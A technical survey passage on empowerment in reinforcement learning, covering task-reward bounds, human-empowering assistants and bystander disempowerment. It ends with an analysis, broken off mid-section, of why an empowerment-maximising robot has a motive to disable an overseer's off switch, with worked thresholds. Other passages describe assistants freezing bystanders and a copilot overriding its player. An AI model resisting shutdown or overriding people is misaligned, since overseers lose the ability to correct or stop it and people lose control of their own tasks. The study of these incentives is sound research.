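A short calculation explains both the correlation and its limits. In a deterministic world where the agent can also stay put, $2^{\mathcal{E}_n(v)}$ is the number of states within $n$ steps of $v$. A state at distance 3 is out of reach at horizons of 0, 1 and 2 steps, so one can find the total distance by counting, at each horizon, the states that are still out of reach. In a connected world of $g$ states,

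$$\sum_{u} d(v,u) = \sum_{n \ge 0}\left(g - 2^{\mathcal{E}_n(v)}\right)$$

For the middle cell of a seven-cell corridor, the terms are 6, 4 and 2, which add up to the correct total of 12. Closeness therefore depends on empowerment at every horizon, and a single horizon gives only one term of the sum. That term is a good guide to the total if states with many neighbours nearby also tend to have many farther away. Salge and colleagues suggest that this may require the world to have a similar structure throughout.

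### The radius of what an agent can reach

Closeness counts steps between separate states, so it has no direct equivalent in a continuous world. Ji and colleagues looked for a kind of centrality that applies to noisy and continuous worlds as well. They replaced action sequences with skills, and the state at a fixed horizon with discounted state occupancy. Let $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ be the set of all occupancies that some policy can produce from the starting state $s_0$. They prove that

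$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Empowerment can be understood through a game between an observer and the agent. The observer guesses, with a single distribution $q$, where the agent will spend its time, and the agent then chooses the behaviour that makes this guess as bad as possible. Empowerment is the error that remains when the observer picks the $q$ with the smallest worst-case error. Geometrically, this $q$ is the centre of the set of reachable occupancies, and empowerment is the set's radius, the distance from the centre to the farthest occupancies.

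For example, the safest guess for the robot at the stiff door gives "open" a probability of 0.2 and "shut" a probability of 0.8. Waiting and pushing are then both 0.322 bits from the guess, and this distance is the robot's empowerment. In any optimal set of skills, every skill that the agent uses is the same distance from the safest guess and lies exactly on the boundary.

The equation follows from a known property of channel capacity. It shows that an empowered state can be called "central" in the precise sense that the set of futures reachable from it has a large radius. This differs from having a low average distance to other states, so the theorem doesn't show when a five-step calculation will find the middle of a maze.

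Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 5 by 5 grid, where the agent needs a key from the top of a corridor to enter some areas. An agent trained to seek potential empowerment walked from the bottom of the corridor to the key, picked it up and returned to the middle cell. That cell is the physical centre with or without the key, but the agent can reach more from it when it has the key. The result fits the corkscrew argument, since nobody had given the agent a reason to enter the locked areas. However, the calculation used the grid's known rules, so the agent did not have to discover what the key was for.

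### Empowerment as time saved

Ji and colleagues also show that empowerment can be read as a saving in time. Suppose the robot is at a junction and has four skills, each of which always takes it to a different room. Somebody wants it in one particular room and returns it to the junction after each failure. The robot needs four attempts on average if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it uses the right skill. Ignoring travel time, the saving is $\log_2 4 - \log_2 1 = 2$ bits, which equals the robot's empowerment.

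In general, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ independent attempts on average. Replacing the probabilities in the mutual information with these waiting times gives

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; E\big[\log_2 \bar{H}(s_0 \to s_+) - \log_2 \bar{H}(s_0 \to s_+ \mid z)\big]$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average number of attempts before one ends in $s_+$, with a new random skill each time in the first term and the same skill $z$ in the second. Each bit of empowerment therefore corresponds to halving the number of attempts, on a logarithmic average.

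Each attempt restarts from the same place, so the number of attempts is not the robot's travel time in steps. The average also covers the destinations that the skills tend to reach, whether or not anybody would want the robot to go there. Ji and colleagues define a related quantity for an agent that continues from wherever each skill leaves it. This quantity measures a reduction in temporal distance, which also makes sense in continuous worlds, but it differs from empowerment.

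The saving is large at bottlenecks, where different directions quickly lead to different places. In an 8 by 8 grid divided by a wall with one opening, Ji and colleagues found the highest empowerment at the opening when $\gamma$ was 0.95, which puts the average future state about 19 steps ahead. When $\gamma$ was 0.5, which puts it about one step ahead, the middles of the two halves also had high empowerment.

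### A guaranteed minimum reward

None of these results yet says how well the agent will do at a task. To answer that, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has learned a set of skills from $s_0$ before it knows its task. Somebody then reveals a reward for every state, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most. Its average reward over all possible tasks is

$$J(s_0) = E_r\Big[\max_z\, E_{s_+ \sim p(\cdot \mid s_0,z)}\big[r(s_+)\big]\Big]$$

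The rewards of different states are independent and Gaussian with a mean of zero. An agent with only one skill would therefore earn nothing on average, and $J$ measures what the agent gains from having a choice. If $I$ is the mutual information between skills and future states, in nats, then

$$J(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x > 0}\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.80$$

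A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The constants work out to about 0.50 units of reward per nat. Skills that achieve 2 nats guarantee an average reward of at least 0.99, and skills that achieve 1 bit guarantee at least 0.34.

The proof has two steps. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average occupancy over all the skills, $b$ a reference distribution that gives every state equal weight, and $u_z = (p_z - \bar{p})/\sqrt{b}$ the departure of skill $z$ from the average. The agent's best skill earns at least as much as the better of skill $z$ and the average behaviour. For Gaussian rewards, the better of those two earns $\lVert u_z \rVert / \sqrt{2\pi}$ on average. A standard inequality then shows that the mutual information can't exceed $c$ times the typical size of these departures:

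$$J(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(E_z\lVert u_z\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\ge\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Ji and colleagues set the variance of each state's reward to $1/b(s)$, which equals the number of states when all have equal weight, so that splitting a state into two identical halves would not change what the agent earns. In a world of 100 equally weighted states, each reward has a standard deviation of 10, so a guarantee of 0.50 per nat is only a twentieth of a standard deviation.

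The guarantee can also be far below what the agent earns. With two certain targets, the guarantee is 0.34 and the agent earns 0.80 on average. With 100 certain targets, the agent has 4.61 nats of empowerment and a guarantee of 2.28, but earns about 25. These figures are illustrative and ignore time spent in the starting state. The gap arises because the proof is based on comparing one skill with the average, which leaves out most of the benefit of choosing among many. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated worlds, where the guarantee was closest to what the agent earned when the agent had strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

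The bound also requires a finite number of states and tasks that favour none of them in advance. Schneider and colleagues' grid roughly met these conditions, because they used every possible cell as a goal. The agent in the theorem, however, never has to learn anything after the task arrives. It knows all the rewards and already has its skills, so the theorem doesn't explain why pre-trained agents learned faster. (Turner and colleagues' theorem on power-seeking also considers uncertain rewards, but it concerns which options optimal agents prefer.)

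### When the less empowered state is better

A higher guaranteed minimum does not mean a higher reward. Suppose the robot can wait in one of two places. From the first, it can always reach whichever of two rooms it chooses. From the second, it can aim for any of three other rooms, reaching the one it chooses with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

The first place gives the robot 1 bit of empowerment. At the second, the best source distribution is uniform over the three target rooms, so the robot's empowerment is $\log_2 3$ minus the entropy of a single attempt's outcome, or $1.585 - 0.922 = 0.66$ bits. Suppose each room's reward is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The better of two rewards is 0.56 on average. The best of three is 0.85 on average, but the robot's imperfect aim multiplies this by $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, which gives an expected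 reward of 0.59.

| | Two rooms, never misses | Three rooms, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |
| Average reward of the best choice | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Chance of reaching a room picked at random from all five | 40% | 48% |

In the last row, the robot has an errand to one of the five rooms instead of a reward for each. The less empowered place is again the better one to wait in. Unreliable aim reduces information more than reward. Compared with perfect aim at three rooms, 80% accuracy removes 58% of the empowerment but only 30% of the average reward.

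With three rooms, the two rankings disagree when the accuracy is between about 78% and 90%. The difference in reward is small here but can be larger with more rooms. With 100 rooms, an accuracy of 27% and misses spread evenly over the other rooms, the robot has 0.96 bits of empowerment and an average reward of 0.66.

Ji and colleagues give a similar example with an accuracy of 23/30, or about 77%. They scale the rewards separately, with a variance of 2 for the two-target world and 3 for the three-target world. This raises the average reward to 0.80 with two targets and 0.95 with three. If all the rewards had the same variance, as they would if both starting places belonged to one world, two certain targets would give a slightly higher average reward, 0.56 compared with 0.55. The example with 80% accuracy shows that the reversal is real, but the size of the gap Ji and colleagues report depends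 on the scaling.

### Smooth rewards and favoured states

The guarantee can fail completely in continuous worlds. The agent on the one-metre rail had 9.97 bits of empowerment with a sensor accurate to the nearest millimetre. An agent on a one-millimetre rail that senses its position to the nearest nanometre would have 19.93 bits.

If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the agent's choice of position can change its reward by up to 1 unit on the long rail but by at most 0.001 on the short rail, even though the agent on the short rail has twice as much empowerment. Ji and colleagues generalize this by proving that, for any number of skills $K$, there is a world in which the skills share $\gamma \log K$ of information with the future but all their destinations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one point. Under any reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance,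 the returns of two skills then differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. This bound still holds with infinitely many skills, when empowerment is infinite.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for finite worlds, where neighbouring states have independent rewards, so a tiny movement can matter a lot. Most physical tasks are closer to the smooth case, because a cup moved a nanometre to the left is just as useful. The noise that designers add to continuous systems keeps empowerment finite, but it helps with later tasks only if it blurs differences that don't matter to those tasks. To choose the noise well, designers need some idea of what the tasks will be.

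When rewards favour some states, empowerment may not help an agent even in a finite world. Suppose a robot can reliably reach any of 100 rooms in a building, and all the rooms give the same reward on any given day. The reward may vary greatly from day to day, but the robot gains nothing from being able to choose a room, even though its empowerment is 6.64 bits. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of skills, so no amount of empowerment guarantees a benefit for every distribution of tasks.

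They also show how the guarantee weakens between the two extremes. If the scaled rewards $\sqrt{b}\,r$ have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the lower bound is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of these rewards in any direction. If two states always have the same reward, this factor is zero and the guarantee disappears. The agent may still benefit from its empowerment, because those two states may have little to do with its choices. Determining whether it will requires comparing what the agent can control with what the tasks reward.

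A designer who knows which tasks are likely can make that comparison directly. If nearly all errands lead to the end of the dead-end corridor, the robot should wait there, even if it has little empowerment there. Waiting at the junction makes sense only if the designer doesn't know where the errands will lead, or if they are spread fairly evenly over the maze.

### Preparing for the worst task

An earlier theorem, in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), also links mutual information to later tasks. The paper studies methods that learn skills by maximising $I(S;Z)$. It examines which initial behaviour would best prepare an agent for the worst possible reward, rather than how well the best ready-made skill performs on average.

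Let $q$ be the occupancy of the agent's initial behaviour. An adversary chooses a reward $r$, and the agent then changes its occupancy to $p$. It pays for any regret, the shortfall from the best reward it could have earned, and for the distance between its old and new behaviour. The theorem says that

$$\min_{q}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{p}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{p^+}E_{p^+}[r] - E_{p}[r]}_{\text{regret}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

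The agent can always remove its regret by switching completely to the best behaviour $p^+$, but it incurs a penalty equal to that behaviour's distance from $q$. The adversary therefore picks a reward whose best behaviour is farthest from $q$, and the agent prepares best by starting at the centre of everything it can reach. This centre and the radius are the same as in the 2026 theorem. The agent can start there by picking one of its learned skills at random, with the probabilities that maximise the mutual information.

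| | 2021 theorem | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Chosen by an adversary | Random, with no state favoured |
| Response to the task | Change the initial behaviour, at a cost | Pick the best ready-made skill |
| Role of mutual information | The worst-case cost after the best preparation | Sets a minimum for the average reward |

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they idealise how the agent adapts. The agent adjusts its state occupancy directly, as if it already knew how each change in its policy would affect the states it visits. A real agent has to find this out by acting, which is usually the slow part of learning a task.

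They also found that each skill in an optimal set is the best possible policy for some reward. But under a mild regularity condition, the set contains at most as many distinct skills as the world has states. In a world with 100 states and 5 actions, that means at most 100 skills, while up to $5^{100}$ policies, a number with 70 digits, can each be best for some reward. In one of their examples with three states, the optimal set had only two distinct skills. Allowing more codes only duplicates existing skills.

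An agent that only chooses among its existing skills will therefore fall short of the best policy for many rewards. This is compatible with the 2026 bound, which compares the agent with one that cannot choose its skill, not one with the best policy for each task.

The 2021 theorem also gives no reason to wait in a more empowered state. It measures regret against the best the agent could have done from the same start, so having more options raises the worst-case regret. If a robot is in a sealed cell where its actions have no effect, its empowerment is zero, and so is its worst-case regret, because it could not have done better.

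## Making an assistant increase a human's empowerment

An assistant that can't tell what a person wants has a similar problem to an agent preparing for an unknown task. The usual approach is to infer the person's goal from their behaviour and help them reach it. The alternative is to increase the person's empowerment and leave the choice of goal to them.

The person's actions $A_H$ become the input of the channel, and the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ becomes part of the channel itself. For a single step,

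$$\mathcal{E}_H(s;\pi_R) = \max_{p(a_H)} I(A_H;S' \mid s), \qquad p(s' \mid s,a_H) = \sum_{a_R}\pi_R(a_R \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a_H,a_R)$$

An agent acting alone can raise its empowerment only by moving to a state where its empowerment is higher. An assistant can lead a person to such a state, but it can also raise the person's empowerment in their current state by changing how it responds to them.

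Suppose a person stands in a hall with one door to a kitchen and another to a study. A heavy crate blocks the study door, and only a robot can move it. If the robot guesses that the person wants the study, it may push the crate in front of the kitchen door, because that door doesn't matter to the goal it has inferred. If the guess is wrong, the robot has done harm by blocking a room the person could enter before. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment puts the crate against a bare wall and leaves both doors clear. The person can then end up in the hall, the kitchen or the study, so their empowerment is 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit when either door is blocked.

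Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *AvE* that opening more doors doesn't always help a person, since a door may be too narrow for them or may be a second door to the same room. They also contrast a robot that clears a blocked hallway with one that carries the person down it. Either way, the person reaches the other end, but they remain the main actor only if the robot clears the hallway.

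### A replacement for Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes human empowerment as one part of a general guide for robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws have many loopholes, and a robot would have to understand words such as "harm" to follow them. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) describes the proposal as a bottom-up alternative to defining in advance how artificial agents should behave.

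Salge and Polani combine three quantities. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself. The person's empowerment gives the robot a reason to protect them, because injury and death reduce what a person can do. The influence of the person's actions on the robot's state makes the robot responsive to the person. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had earlier designed computer-game companions with a similar combination, but their third quantity measured the companion's influence on the player.

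Protecting the person in this way still leaves them free to take some risks. A robot that locked somebody indoors to prevent accidents would lower their empowerment, and Salge said when the paper appeared that he did not want robots to protect people oppressively.

But the three quantities can conflict. A robot that added them would give up 1 bit of the person's empowerment to gain 2 bits of its own, whereas Asimov's laws put the robot's survival last. Salge and Polani presented only proof-of-principle scenarios, which can't show how well such a combination would work among real people. The learned assistants that followed left the robot's own empowerment out of the objective.

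### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues believed their empowerment-based method was the first to assist real people successfully. Like the agents described earlier, their assistant earns an empowerment bonus on top of its other rewards, but the bonus depends on the person's empowerment instead of the assistant's. The other rewards cover anything the assistant should do regardless of what the person wants, such as avoiding collisions.

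Du and colleagues first tested their assistant in a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's moves, using 100 trials with random goals. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

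| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

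Goal inference was best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. Otherwise the assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, as the robot did with the crate. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. A real person would probably have pointed or complained, so the experiment may exaggerate how often goal inference fails permanently. The assistant never caused this deadlock when it increased empowerment instead, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

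Du and colleagues then moved to Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Calculating empowerment during play would have been too slow, so they used a proxy. From each state, the program simulates ten random action sequences and computes the variance of the lander's final positions. Unlike empowerment, variance increases with noise, such as random gusts of wind, so Du and colleagues assumed that noise was small and the same everywhere.

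Du and colleagues trained two versions of a copilot that shared the controls with the player. The copilot could not see the flags, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs. Both versions received a reward for successful landings, and one also received the empowerment bonus. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each version, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

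The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the lander, which made it easier to steer. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot had made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher on average, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. The evidence for better landings is therefore stronger than the evidence for a greater sense of control.

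When Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering, because a lander can reach more places from the air than after it has landed. The bonus worked only alongside a reward for landing, so the assistant needed to know that the player wanted to land, but it didn't need to know where.

### Learning from what a person does

Random simulations cover less and less of what could happen as a world becomes more complex. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead trained an assistant to increase the person's effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

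$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(A^H_t;S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $S^+$ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. The sum lets the assistant act now to give the person more influence later.

The assistant estimates this quantity by contrastive learning. As in CF-Empowerment, it takes the score of a network that sees the person's action and subtracts the score of one that does not. Up to a constant, the assistant's reward is then

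$$r = \log_2\frac{p(s^+ \mid s,a_R,a_H)}{p(s^+ \mid s,a_R)}$$

The assistant needs to observe the person's actions but not to know whether the person is pleased with the result.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this objective and the person's own reward. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $J$ is the average reward the person earns and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed minimum of $J$. The proof assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, that every state is reachable, and that the possible rewards favour no state in advance. The last assumption is the weakest, as it was in Ji and colleagues' guarantee for a single agent. The bound describes an average over people whose goals cover the whole world evenly,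 and it promises nothing to a person who wants one particular thing.

In the block world, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' proxy with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the proxy fell below an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the methods in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. These are the average scores:

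| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most informative comparison, because it matched or beat both other methods in nearly every case. Effective empowerment improved on it by 21% to 40%. The large gap over reward inference in the Cramped Room reflects how badly that version of reward inference worked more than any weakness of goal inference in general.

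In one recorded game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the partner's action. A partner in a hurry might have preferred the assistant to fill the other pot. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people, who might react differently to such help.

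### Completing only the predictable code

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from a coding assistant and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to decide where a suggestion should stop. Routine code is easy to predict, so each word of it carries little information about how the program will turn out. The assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

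The method uses a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text called tokens. Training takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and measures how predictable the continuation is. With $\ell_{1:n}$ for the text so far, the length of the suggestion is

$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ a threshold. The assistant then learns to write exactly these $i^*$ tokens and stop. It needs only finished programs, without ratings from programmers.

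The next token's entropy is an upper bound on the information the token carries about the finished program, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment. Unpredictable text can have low effective empowerment too, because a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. The method therefore finds places where the programmer has little control, but it can't confirm that the programmer has much control where the suggestion stops.

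Ellis and colleagues trained small models as assistants, using attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote these solutions and also played the programmer in the main simulated test. Gemma solved more of the 554 new problems with the empowerment-trained assistants than with any of the alternatives, including assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The advantage persisted when a different model played the programmer, so it did not depend entirely on using Gemma for both roles.

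Eighteen people then tried one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| | Empowerment training | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
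| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference and the differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Most participants (61%) also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be due to chance. The figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, and read about a third as much suggested text with the trained one. Participants may have valued fewer interruptions at least as much as control. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, because the other assistant wasn't trained in when to stop.

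The assistant in the user study also suggested text that went well beyond the obvious. Its threshold of $\eta = 4$ accepts any continuation with a probability above about 6%, while the threshold of 0.32 used in the simulations requires 80%. For a 20-token suggestion, 6% still means an average probability of about 87% per token.

### Control over things nobody wants

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig analyse this gap in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* by comparing empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham. That measure is based on how likely the person would be to reach each goal on a list of possible goals if they tried.

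The link between them is goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal $G$ and the path $\xi$ that events take. It measures how much an observer could learn about what the person was trying to do. The three quantities form a chain:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A_H \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_H$$

Here $B$ is a minimum that rises with the person's ability to reach their goals. The third term is the directed information their behaviour produces, and $\mathcal{E}_H$ is closed-loop empowerment over the whole path.

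Suppose a person has one of four equally likely, mutually exclusive goals and would reach any of them 90% of the time. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got is right at least nine times out of ten. Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain such an observer can remain, leaves at most 0.63 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. Goal revelation, and therefore empowerment, must be at least 1.37 bits. (The numbers are an illustration.)

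The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can either let the person reach any of four goals or give them a board of seven switches that affect nothing they care about. The person has three steps. With the switches, they can flip at most one per step, which allows $8^3 = 512$ paths, or 9 bits. With the goals, they can reach one of the four at one of three times or never reach any, which allows only 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switchboard, which leaves every goal out of reach. It makes the same choice if only final states count, as in the basic definition, because the switches then give 6 bits and the goals 2.32.

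Effective empowerment partly avoids this trap, because a person pursuing a goal would ignore the switches. But it doesn't measure whether the person reaches that goal. Suppose a lift with two buttons takes a person to the intended floor 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. The outcome reveals 0.9 bits about where the person wanted to go. This is still true if somebody swaps the wires, although the person now never reaches the right floor. The calculation assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button for each floor. Somebody who noticed the swap could press the other one, so the loss is permanent only if people can't learn how the controls work.

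These cases are extreme by design. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no control was wasted. Empowerment and goal revelation usually ranked these situations similarly. Among 50 situations, the same one ranked first on both measures 57.8% of the time, and the one with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

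Empowerment is therefore a reasonable substitute for the ability to reach goals when most of what a person can affect matters to them. This is often not true in real environments, where people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. A designer can leave the dust out of the channel, or reward the ability to reach listed goals directly, but both require some knowledge of what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant could also exploit which goals are listed, and they do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

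### Wanting outcomes more than options

People often give up options for something they value more. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that tried to keep the family's options open might discourage them from having a child, which wouldn't help them if they wanted one. The hovering copilot similarly preserved the pilot's options at the expense of what the pilot wanted to do.

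Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that the principle can nevertheless serve as a target for very capable AI. Cannell reasons that almost everyone, whatever they value, would like more health, wealth, power and options for the future, so a system that increased human empowerment would not need a complete account of human values. Cannell also explains many human motives, including curiosity and the desire for status, as ways of gaining empowerment.

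In the discussion that followed, Cannell accepted that a system maximising only empowerment would always prefer future options to present enjoyment. It would never approve of spending $100 on a good meal, because the money could buy something else later. This is why the title includes "almost". Cannell proposes to model people's short-term enjoyment separately and expects this to be much easier than modelling everything they want in the long term.

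*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* disputes the account of human motives behind this argument. People may do something that increases their empowerment because they have an innate drive to do it, or because they have learned from experience, worked out, or heard from others that it is useful. The critic thinks the desire for status is largely innate. One reason is that people differ, partly for genetic reasons, in how much they care about status, which would be odd if everybody wanted it only as a means to other things.

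The disagreement matters because an assistant could safely replace something people value only as a means with a better means, but not something they value for itself. If friendship were only a way to gain influence, people would lose nothing by trading it for more influence. Cannell's proposal becomes harder to carry out the more things people value for themselves, since the separate model would have to include them. Another participant in the discussion accepted the objective but doubted that training would reliably produce a system that pursued it, and feared that the resulting system might deceive people instead.

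People may also have more options than they can use. An extra action can never lower potential empowerment, because the best source distribution can ignore it. Effective empowerment does not solve this problem either. A person who picks one of 64 unfamiliar buttons at random has 6 bits of it if each button does something different. Ellis and colleagues' participants preferred the assistant with fewer and shorter suggestions, but this is only indirect evidence that too many options are a problem, since participants could reject a suggestion and write whatever they liked.

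An assistant could avoid some of these objections by helping directly when it knows the person's goal and protecting the person's options only while it is unsure. Du and colleagues recommend inferring the goal when an assistant can do so accurately, and suggest combining this with empowerment. In their block world, an assistant that had wrongly covered the goal could have uncovered it by switching to empowerment.

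### One person's gain and another's loss

An assistant that serves one person may reduce what other people can do. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager gives the manager more flexibility and everyone else less. Yang and colleagues measure this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They compare the bystander's effective empowerment with a trained assistant, $\pi_A$, and with a reference assistant, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

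$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $J_B$ is the discounted sum of the bystander's empowerment over an episode. The reference assistant acts at random. A positive $D_B$ means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 grids of 5 by 5 cells, each with a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for their own goal, which moved to a new place when they reached it. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's three-step empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither assistant received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 grids per row.

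| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem therefore also occurs with goal inference, which was significantly worse in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to intervene.

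In the grids with the largest losses, the bystander lost control in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed that corner. This second case counts as harm compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box and freed the bystander, but not compared with having no assistant, because the bystander would still have been trapped. The percentages therefore combine harm with failure to help, and they don't show how much control each bystander lost.

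Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 grids, and the original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues know of no objective way to decide whether that is right. An assistant with many bystanders would also need to know what actions each could take.

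The choice of whom to empower is partly political. Myers and colleagues note that practitioners would have to make this choice in the context of a history of unequal power. They also note that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a system that reduces a chosen person's control, such as a political opponent's.

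## Whether empowerment gives an agent a motive to stay in control

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a penalty for being off. Once it is off, every command has the same result, so its empowerment is zero. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues make this argument about any state that an agent cannot leave. They add that a highly empowered agent should also avoid paths that leave it fewer options later. The agent therefore also has a reason to avoid confinement and the loss of tools or access.

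### What a shutdown costs

Suppose a robot can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. An overseer then gets an off switch and uses it 20% of the time, whatever the robot does. In the other 80% of cases, the outcome still identifies the robot's action. The robot's empowerment falls to $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ bits, and disabling the switch would restore the lost 0.6 bits.

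Whether the robot should disable the switch depends on what else it values. If disabling it reduces task reward by 0.5 and each bit of empowerment adds $\beta$ to the robot's reward, saving an expected 0.6 bits is worthwhile when $0.6\beta > 0.5$, or when $\beta$ is above about 0.83. The threshold is much lower if the robot maximises the discounted sum of its future empowerment. Suppose the 20% risk arises only once but the shutdown is permanent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that keeps 3 bits in every later state has a discounted total of 300 bits, and the risk lowers the expected total to 240. Disabling the switch is then worthwhile for any $\beta$ above about 0.008.

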